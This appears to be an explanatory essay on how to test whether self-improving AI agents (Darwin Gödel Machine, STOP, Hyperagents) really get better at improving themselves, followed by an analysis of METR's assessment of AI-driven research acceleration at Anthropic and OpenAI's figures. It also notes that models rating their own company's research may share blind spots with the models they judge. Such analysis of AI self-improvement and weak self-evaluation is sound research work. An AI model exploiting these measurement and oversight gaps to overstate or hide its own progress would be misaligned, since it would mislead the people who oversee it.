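Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts by solving 20% of its tasks, and the same unchanged program writes all the edits. If each accepted edit removes a tenth of the remaining failures, then after ten accepted edits the agent solves

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.72$$

of its tasks. The score has more than tripled because the edits accumulate in the agent's code, although the program that wrote them never changed.

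In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent write every edit. The best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20.0% to 39.0%, compared with 50.0% for the full system, in which later agents do the editing. Roughly 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain therefore did not depend on a better improver.

A flattening curve can mislead as well, since the improver may be getting better while the remaining bugs get harder.

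### The swap experiment

The direct test takes the improvers of generation 0 and generation 10 and lets each work on its own copy of the same agent. Let $A$ be that starting agent, $B$ the budget, and $U$ the success rate on held-out tasks. The average gain from improver $I$ is

$$G(I) = E\left[U(\text{best agent } I \text{ makes from } A \text{ within } B) - U(A)\right],$$

and the later improver is better if $G(I_{10})$ is larger than $G(I_0)$. In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent edits itself, the experimenter gives the generation-10 agent a copy of the starting agent's code and asks it to improve that copy instead of its own.

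Both improvers need the same starting agent because a late improver that continues from its own latest agent has only the hard problems left. They also need the same base model and the same rule for picking the best agent at the end. The budget is harder to equalise. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that equal numbers of generations may use different amounts of computing resources, since some candidates take longer to run than others. It recommends reporting the held-out gain against the number of evaluations, the tokens and the computing time.

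A larger budget can easily be mistaken for greater skill. *Skill∞* (2026), which optimises written skills for agents, gave the same improver one, two or eight candidates to try. The pass rate of the resulting agents rose from 47.5% with one candidate to 82.5% with eight. The search was already known to help on these tasks, so the effect is probably smaller on others. Even so, if a late improver uses more tokens per round and this goes unnoticed, it could look much better than an early one for that reason alone.

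The tasks should be new to both improvers. The generation-10 bug-fixer already has the search tool in its own code, so if the experimenter asks it to make the original agent better at fixing bugs, it can copy the tool across. Copying is recall, and is little evidence that the bug-fixer can find the next improvement. It would be fairer to have both improvers build, say, an agent that grades essays.

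Both improvers should also stay frozen during the test. Otherwise the early one can rewrite itself and catch up, and the result reflects both how good it was at the start and how fast it learns.

### Controls

Even when a full run beats expectations, several ordinary mechanisms could be responsible. Each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Improver frozen for the whole run | One unchanged improver's edits add up |
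| No archive | Returning to old versions matters more than who writes the edits |
| Random edits | The gate picks winners from many poor candidates |
| Same computation spent on repeated attempts | The system tries more often but no more cleverly |

Completely random changes to code almost always break it, so they are too weak a control. A better control has a model propose edits without seeing any logs, or draws edits at random from a fixed list. If this control does as well as the real improver, reading the logs didn't help.

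Controlling for repeated attempts matters because extra tries alone can raise a score a great deal. An agent that has a 20% chance on every task and always recognises a correct answer would solve 59% of tasks if given four tries at each. Real agents gain less, since they can't always tell which attempt succeeded and they fail some tasks every time. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents made several attempts and chose among them, and Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents cost more to run than the first. A fair comparison would give the first agent as many tokens per task as the later ones.

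*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one run of Group-Evolving Agents, all the versions collectively solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than the best single version did. Some of that surplus reflects different skills in different versions, and some is what any agent would gain from many tries.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose ten runs with the old improver bring an average gain of 6 points and ten runs with the new one bring 9, with a standard deviation of 4 points in each group. The difference is 3 points, and its standard error is

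$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{10} + \frac{4^2}{10}} \approx 1.8.$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points, so the new improver could be slightly worse or more than twice as good. If the true difference is 3 points, an experiment of this size has little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The number of runs per group that would detect a difference $d$ with 80% probability, given a standard deviation $\sigma$, is about

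$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 16}{9} \approx 28.$$

One Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, so 56 runs would cost about $1.2 million. Cheaper tasks would cut this a lot. Zhang and colleagues spent about $5 testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises, compared with $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. Pairing the runs would reduce the number needed. If the two improvers in each pair start from the same agent, each pair uses a different agent, and the two improvers' gains have a correlation of 0.5, about 14 pairs (28 runs) are enough.

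Repeating the test with one generation-10 improver shows only how good that improver is. To claim that the loop reliably produces better improvers, a team has to run the whole loop several times and test one late improver from each run. It should also decide beforehand which generation to test, because choosing the improver that did best in the swap would bias the result upward, as picking the best of many scores does.

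### What a claim of acceleration needs

Even a successful swap doesn't show that the loop is speeding up, because improvements also get harder to find as the loop runs. Suppose each generation's improver gets 10% more gain per dollar from a fixed starting agent, while each new improvement is 20% harder to find. By generation 10, the improver is 2.6 times as good as the first, which any swap experiment of reasonable size would detect, but the loop's gain per dollar has fallen to $(1.1/1.2)^{10}$, or 42%, of what it was.

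Showing that improvement is accelerating therefore requires measuring performance at several generations and recording the resources each one used. Ren and colleagues recommend tracking performance over the whole series of updates under a cumulative budget, which should count failed candidates and testing as well as accepted edits.

The evaluation should also count the resources used to improve the improver. In *Skill∞*, the self-improvement stage used about as many tokens as eleven ordinary skill optimisations. Including that stage raises the average token use per skill to 2.1 times what it would otherwise be if the system optimises 10 skills, but only 1.11 times if it optimises 100. An improver that looks efficient when its development is left out may therefore not have been worth developing if it is rarely used.

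### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer measured the improver directly as early as 2023. Its improver is a short program that takes a solution to some problem, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one according to a scoring function. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take its own source code as the solution to be improved. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) writes this as

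$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L),$$

where $L$ is the language model and $\hat{u}$ is a score for improvers. An improver earns a high $\hat{u}$ when it makes other solutions better, so the system selects for improving ability and not for task performance. The bet behind this design is that programs good at improving solutions will also be good at improving themselves.

The outcome depended on the base model. Over successive rounds, average performance rose with GPT-4 and fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, so a result with one model is weak evidence about another. Both models are long out of date, but *RSIFlow* (2026) found a similar dependence. It ran its improver on three base models for five rounds, and the model's strength affected how much improvement accumulated.

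### The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran three, all mentioned earlier. One froze the improver, one removed the archive, and one always used the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children that could still edit code | Cost of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
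| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Improver frozen | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given | not given |

The 11-point gap between the first two rows is promising. On Polyglot, a single run with the improver frozen scored 28.0%, while the full system averaged 40.7% over three runs. If freezing the improver made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, given the small spread between those three runs.

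Each variant ran for 80 rounds, but the full system cost more than twice as much as the frozen one, partly because more of its children worked well enough to go through full testing. A second frozen run would have used up most of the difference, and taking the better of the two runs would probably add only a point or two, so the extra spending alone is unlikely to explain the gap in scores.

The last row casts more doubt on the claim that a better improver made the difference. Changing the rule for choosing parents, while still letting the improver evolve, lowered the score about as much as freezing the improver did. Each variant was run only once on SWE-bench, so it is unclear how much of either effect is luck.

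The share of working children seems to measure the improver more directly, because a better editor should break its own code less often, but it also depends on the quality of the code being edited. In the run without an archive, a bad edit became the starting point for every later one, and the share was as low as with the frozen improver, even though the improver could change.

Even if the effect is real, it could simply come from better editing tools. The frozen improver could only overwrite whole files, which gets riskier as the agent's code grows, whereas later agents could replace a single line. That ability makes them better improvers, but an agent can gain it only once.

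### Coding skill and the skill of self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself. The weak correlations described earlier already cast doubt on this. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom also built the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested the assumption by applying the system to tasks that don't involve coding. They note that there is no reason to expect an agent trained to write better poetry to become better at editing its own program.

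They first adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to two new tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Its agents became much better at both. They then took one agent from each of five runs and asked it to build an agent for a third task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. After 50 rounds the median gain was 0.0, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.010. Improving at the first two tasks had not made the agents better at improving an agent for a new one.

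Agents could not rewrite the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step, which may partly explain the failure. The result still shows that task scores can rise a long way without any general skill at improving, so a builder can't use task scores to measure that skill.

### An improver that can rewrite itself

A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a task agent and an improver, and the improver may edit any part of the program, including itself. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but drops the fixed diagnosis step. The improver starts with two tools and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It cannot change the base models, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

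The team ran each variant five times, for 100 rounds each. The table gives median scores on held-out tests with 95% intervals.

| Variant | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
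| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The paper-review gap exaggerates the effect. The starting agent scored zero because it formatted its answers incorrectly. Each answer is either "accept" or "reject", so correctly formatted guesses would score about half. Much of the difference between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore reflects whether an improver fixed the format, which is useful but only one repair. The robot gap is smaller but more convincing, because the frozen improver made progress on that task and its interval is entirely below the full system's.

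*Hyperagents* reports the full system's lead over both ablations as statistically significant at the 5% level in a signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, that test can't give a two-sided p-value below 6.25%, so the claim must rely on a one-sided test or pooled results. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant on either task.

The editable improver brought no visible advantage in coding itself. The median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231 to 0.280), while the original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 0.307.

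A 100-round run used about 83.6 million tokens, of which 33 million went on writing edits and the rest on testing.

### Moving the evolved improver to a new task

*Hyperagents* also reports an experiment very close to the swap experiment. The team took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot rewards, froze its improver, and gave it 50 rounds to build a maths grader. They then separated the two halves of the program by sorting its stored edits by the file each one changed, so they could transfer only the improver, only the task agent, both, or neither. The table shows how much the test score rose in each run.

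| Transferred part | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All five runs with the evolved improver beat all five with the original. If the two were equally good, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The average gains differ by 58 points, with a standard error of about 3, so five runs are enough here, while the earlier example needed 28. This is the best published evidence that a loop can produce a better improver and that the improver's skill carries over to a task that is new to it.

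It is less certain how much better the improver became. The maths grader started with a score of zero because its answers were badly formatted, so any improver that fixes the format produces a large gain at once, and much of the remaining gain comes from the base model's existing ability. A full run of 200 rounds that used a transferred improver and started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, raised the test score only from 0.670 to 0.700. A swap that started from a working grader would better measure the improver's skill.

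The evolved improvers may also have worked longer. *Hyperagents* matched the number of rounds but states that it did not match computation. An evolved improver could make more model calls in each round, up to a time limit.

Nor were these typical late-generation improvers. From each run the team chose the agent $i$ with the highest growth score,

$$G_\gamma(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,\gamma^{\text{dist}(i,j)},$$

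where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score, dist counts the generations between two agents, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. For example, a child that scores 10 points higher counts for 6, and a grandchild that scores 20 higher counts for 7.2, which gives an average of 6.6. The choice used only scores from the old tasks, so it doesn't inflate the result on the new one. It does mean that the test compared the first improver with the most promising one in the archive, whatever its generation.

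In a longer experiment, both improvers could keep rewriting themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference could easily be due to chance. The transferred hyperagent's earlier experience gave it a large head start, but this had mostly disappeared by the end, perhaps because both sets of runs were approaching the limits of their base model. *Hyperagents* calls the result evidence that improvements may accumulate, but says it does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

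When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their rules scored 0.491 on average, above random choice (0.428) but below the hand-written rule (0.532). None of these differences was significant either.

### Comparisons from the autumn of 2026

The swap is still rare. In their October 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues found only 4 studies that compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starts with matched budgets, 15% of those they checked for this. Another 3 used the same start but didn't state that the budgets were equal. A further 7 compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. Chen and colleagues stress that such a run tests whether letting the improver change is useful, not whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start.

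*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) comes close to the ideal design. It improved one system twice with the same budget, once with the original improver and once with a version the system had rewritten. The original improver added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks, and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver's advantage ranged from 1.6 points on command-line tasks to 3.3 on competition maths. Both improvers made their largest and smallest gains on the same benchmarks, so the rewritten one seems to make the same kinds of improvements, but larger.

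If single runs varied by 4 points, as in the earlier example, confirming a difference of 2.3 points would take about 48 runs per group. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the noise, but the comparison covers only one starting system. If the two improvers were equally good, one of them would still do better on all four benchmarks about an eighth of the time.

*RSIFlow* ran successive versions of its improver on the same initial agent and reports that later ones did better. A claim of acceleration would require testing more than two versions. However, the improver can update the task agent's model as well as its scaffold (the software around the model), so the result doesn't apply directly to loops that change only the scaffold.

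### Replications, other models and plateaus

Outside teams have mostly rerun these systems to compare final scores, which tests the search but not the improver. *MetaShare* (2026), which has several improvers share what they learn from failures, reran Hyperagents on Polyglot but took Hyperagents' scores on the other tasks from the original paper. The rerun was inexact because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the edits, Anthropic having retired the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results that depend on a commercial model may become impossible to replicate within a year or two. The *Hyperagents* team has released its logs, prompts and agents partly for this reason.

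*MetaShare* matched or exceeded the Hyperagents scores in far fewer generations. Each of its generations uses three improvers, so writing the edits costs about three times as much, but the total cost stays in the same range because most of it comes from testing. The drop in generations therefore doesn't mean a proportional speed-up.

Yan and colleagues reran Group-Evolving Agents more carefully, comparing it with their own method, which studies the records of every version before proposing an edit. They gave both methods the same models, starting agent and schedule, and ran each twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On each benchmark, every run of their method had a higher search score than every run of Group-Evolving Agents, which would happen by luck about once in 120 tries. Their method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. The comparison shows that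 researchers can afford to match conditions, repeat runs and report token use. It doesn't show an AI getting better at improving itself, because people designed both methods.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests show that its evolved tools are useful in new settings, but not whether its skill at improving agents also transfers. As earlier examples showed, the final agent kept its advantage on a different benchmark and, in some cases, with a different base model. With o3-mini as the base model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 33.0% of 200 tasks, against 23.0% for the starting agent. An agent evolved mainly on Python exercises also did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. Testing whether the skill at improving transfers would require giving the first and last agents the same new base model and having each improve the same third agent.

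All of these systems eventually slow down. The Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen variant slowed after its early rounds, hyperagents level off within a few hundred rounds, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* attributes a later and higher plateau to its rewritten improver. A plateau may mean that the improver has stopped getting better, that the base model has reached its limit, or that few solvable tasks remain. To help distinguish these causes, the swap could be run with improvers from before and after the plateau, on new tasks that leave plenty of room for improvement. If the later improver still does better on those tasks, the old tasks were limiting progress.

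## Judging AI companies' claims that AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and some now publish figures on how much this helps, but the figures are hard to compare. One company says its model leads about a quarter of its research, while its staff say the same family of models makes them twelve times as productive. In November 2026 METR, which measures AI capabilities, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was the main reason. The evidence for the speed-up is fairly good, at least on tasks that are easy to grade, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker, and outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

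### Why a company has no control run

When the bug-fixing agent adds a search tool, one program writes the change, one gate accepts it, and a researcher can run the old and new versions side by side. When a company trains a new model, many people and many copies of the current model write code, prepare data and run experiments, and they accept thousands of small changes for different reasons. The company can't repeat the same year with the same staff and no AI for comparison. Even a version of the swap experiment, with an old and a new model each assisting on the same research programme, would take months.

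The usual substitute is to compare the company with its own past. Suppose its models improve twice as fast this year as last year. AI assistance could explain this, but so could several other changes:

- the company increased its computing power faster than before
- it hired more researchers, or better ones
- its researchers had good ideas that would have worked just as well without AI
- it obtained better training data
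- it trained its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores rose faster than general ability

These causes also interact. If hiring alone would raise a team's output by 20% and AI alone by 50%, the two together might raise it by 80%, because $1.2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$. The separate gains add up to 70 percentage points, and there is no correct way to divide the other 10 between hiring and AI.

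Small trials can have a proper control, but they answer a narrower question. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes one that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterward they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Those tools are long out of date. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes an early 2026 update in which METR said that AI probably helped programmers more by then, but that its new data was only very weak evidence of how much. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

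### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

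The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, which affects the ratio. Suppose a model can handle one-hour tasks at first, four-hour tasks after a year and 64-hour tasks after two. Its progress was 20 times faster in the second year if measured in hours (a gain of 60 against 3), but only twice as fast if measured in doublings (4 against 2). METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about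 equally well, so we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether the rate nearly tripled or hardly changed.

It is also hard to tell a lasting change from a single jump. Suppose the index usually rises by 10 points a year but rose by 19 in the past year. A single breakthrough might have added the extra 9 points, in which case next year's gain will be 10 again. Or the company might now be improving at 19 points a year. Finding out which is true requires scores from later models.

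METR had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. METR could put them on the same timeline as released models by using the date when most employees gained access. The newer models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

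### From a faster index to a cause

METR's main conclusion is a judgment based on the index and other evidence. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The team disagreed among themselves, and METR said it was less sure how far the speed-up extended to broader and vaguer tasks.

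Of its findings about the cause of the acceleration, METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. If training compute grew threefold every year, it would help models improve every year, but it would not explain why they began to improve faster in late 2025. The finding covers only the computing power used for training. A company can also use more computing power for experiments or for running the AI agents that help its researchers, and running those agents is part of the AI contribution that METR was trying to measure.

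The researchers METR interviewed gave a plausible account of how AI could speed up their work. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR heard that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

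In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and a large personal gain need not speed up the whole company.

METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It reached the 80% figure by subjectively weighing the evidence, without using a formula. How much AI alone speeds up progress also depends on the total acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.24 times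 as fast.

| Figure | What it describes | How METR got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the benchmark index after October 2025, relative to before | Statistical fit to scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under other assumptions about task difficulty | Alternative fits |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | Judgment of most of the team |
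| About 80% | Share of the present acceleration due to AI | Subjective estimate |
| About 12 | Employees' productivity with the best internal model | Slack polls, treated as very weak evidence |

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could publish its broad conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

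The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Anyone can collect the public benchmark scores of released models and look for an acceleration. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with those models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The case for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. They also lack the full evidence behind the 80% and the compute records needed to confirm that training compute was not the cause.

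METR's statement about bottlenecks is even harder to assess. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, readers cannot tell how large the remaining doubts are.

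Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This argument is reasonable for a training technique but weaker for a total such as the growth rate of training compute, which reveals much less about how to copy the work, though even a total can be commercially valuable.

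METR has some independence from AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving quickly. This is another reason to want evidence that others can check, but it doesn't suggest that METR's conclusion is wrong. METR's estimate was less flattering to Anthropic than it might seem, because it showed that the company's earlier public estimates had been too low.

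### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Those statements appeared in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. In the February 2026 report, the company put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low". In its review that spring, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that METR criticised. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, its argument dealt with full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then.

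METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR also wrote an updated review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make. Neither version of the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

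Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the period up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than in its previous report, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

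METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

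In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company has crossed a line at 2. The answer then depends on the burden of proof, as it does for a safety test with too few requests. A rule that requires proof that the speed-up is above 2 would treat the line as not crossed, while a rule that requires proof that it is below 2 would treat the line as crossed. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, which is meant to prompt action before the evidence is conclusive.

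### Why the companies' figures differ

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the rating models could share blind spots with the models whose work they were judging. According to Mowshowitz, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, a technical and safety report from the same month, gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5.

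The 26% and the doubling describe different things. Suppose the share refers to working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would speed up by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35.$$

Anthropic could still be doing research twice as fast, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or no faster, if people would have done Claude's share just as quickly.

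The twelvefold gain in the polls can fit with a doubling too. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $s = 12$ and $f = 0.5$, this is about 1.8. The other half of the work might be waiting for training runs to finish, which a faster programmer can't shorten. The employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind, though the 2025 trial suggests they may not be.

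OpenAI mainly reports how its agents perform on research tasks. In *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026, it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judged the results.

In an update on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents that fail most of these tasks can still fit the definition of an "intern" capable of tasks lasting days, because the definition sets no success rate. It also allows human direction, while the update counts only tasks that agents finished on their own.

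The rates also varied widely with the kind of work:

| Type of task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

This variation makes the rise from 23% to 46% hard to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code for the systems that run models, and the agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate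 could explain part of the gain. Such changes could also make the gain look smaller than it is, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

Other figures in the update measure how much the company uses AI. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Heavy use shows that researchers find agents worth running, but it is weak evidence of good results, since ten quick experiments may all fail.

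OpenAI came closer to measuring value when it asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who thinks 60% of the team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them is estimating that agents multiply each person's output by about $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$. The question was hypothetical, but it made people consider a trade-off, and the resulting estimate is far below 12.

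OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas in its recent models. Those who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attributed all the core ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights, and another said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. This is an example of the human-ideas explanation. People can supply every main idea and still get much further with AI, because it lets them test more ideas in the same time.

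OpenAI also tracks an internal version of the Epoch index, which rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, much less than Anthropic's near-doubling. But the figures come from different versions of the index, and their periods overlap, so the comparison would miss much of any acceleration. The companies may also really differ, particularly if Anthropic was slow before late 2025.

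### The sceptical reading

Someone can accept METR's numbers and still doubt that AI has doubled the pace of research, because the index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research also involves decisions with no answer to grade against, such as which experiment to run next. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledged the speed-up might be limited to gradable tasks and might not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Tasks with clear grades are also the easiest to train on, so scores on them will probably rise faster than general ability.

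METR also questioned the baseline, listing reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal growth would have been 1.3 times what Anthropic achieved, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. Some of the speedup in late 2025 could have come from hiring or from fixing ordinary problems, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in it.

METR also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, AI might soon automate more research tasks, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Sceptics therefore have stronger grounds for questioning what caused the acceleration and whether the gains extend to open-ended work. They have weaker grounds for doubting that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on the tasks in the index, since the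 estimate stayed above 1 under all the assumptions METR tried.

### The alarmed reading

Mowshowitz takes the same findings as a sign that AI could fully automate its own development in 2027. He points out that they surprised the people with the most access. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also thinks that METR could publish only part of its evidence, and that the unpublished part makes a stronger case.

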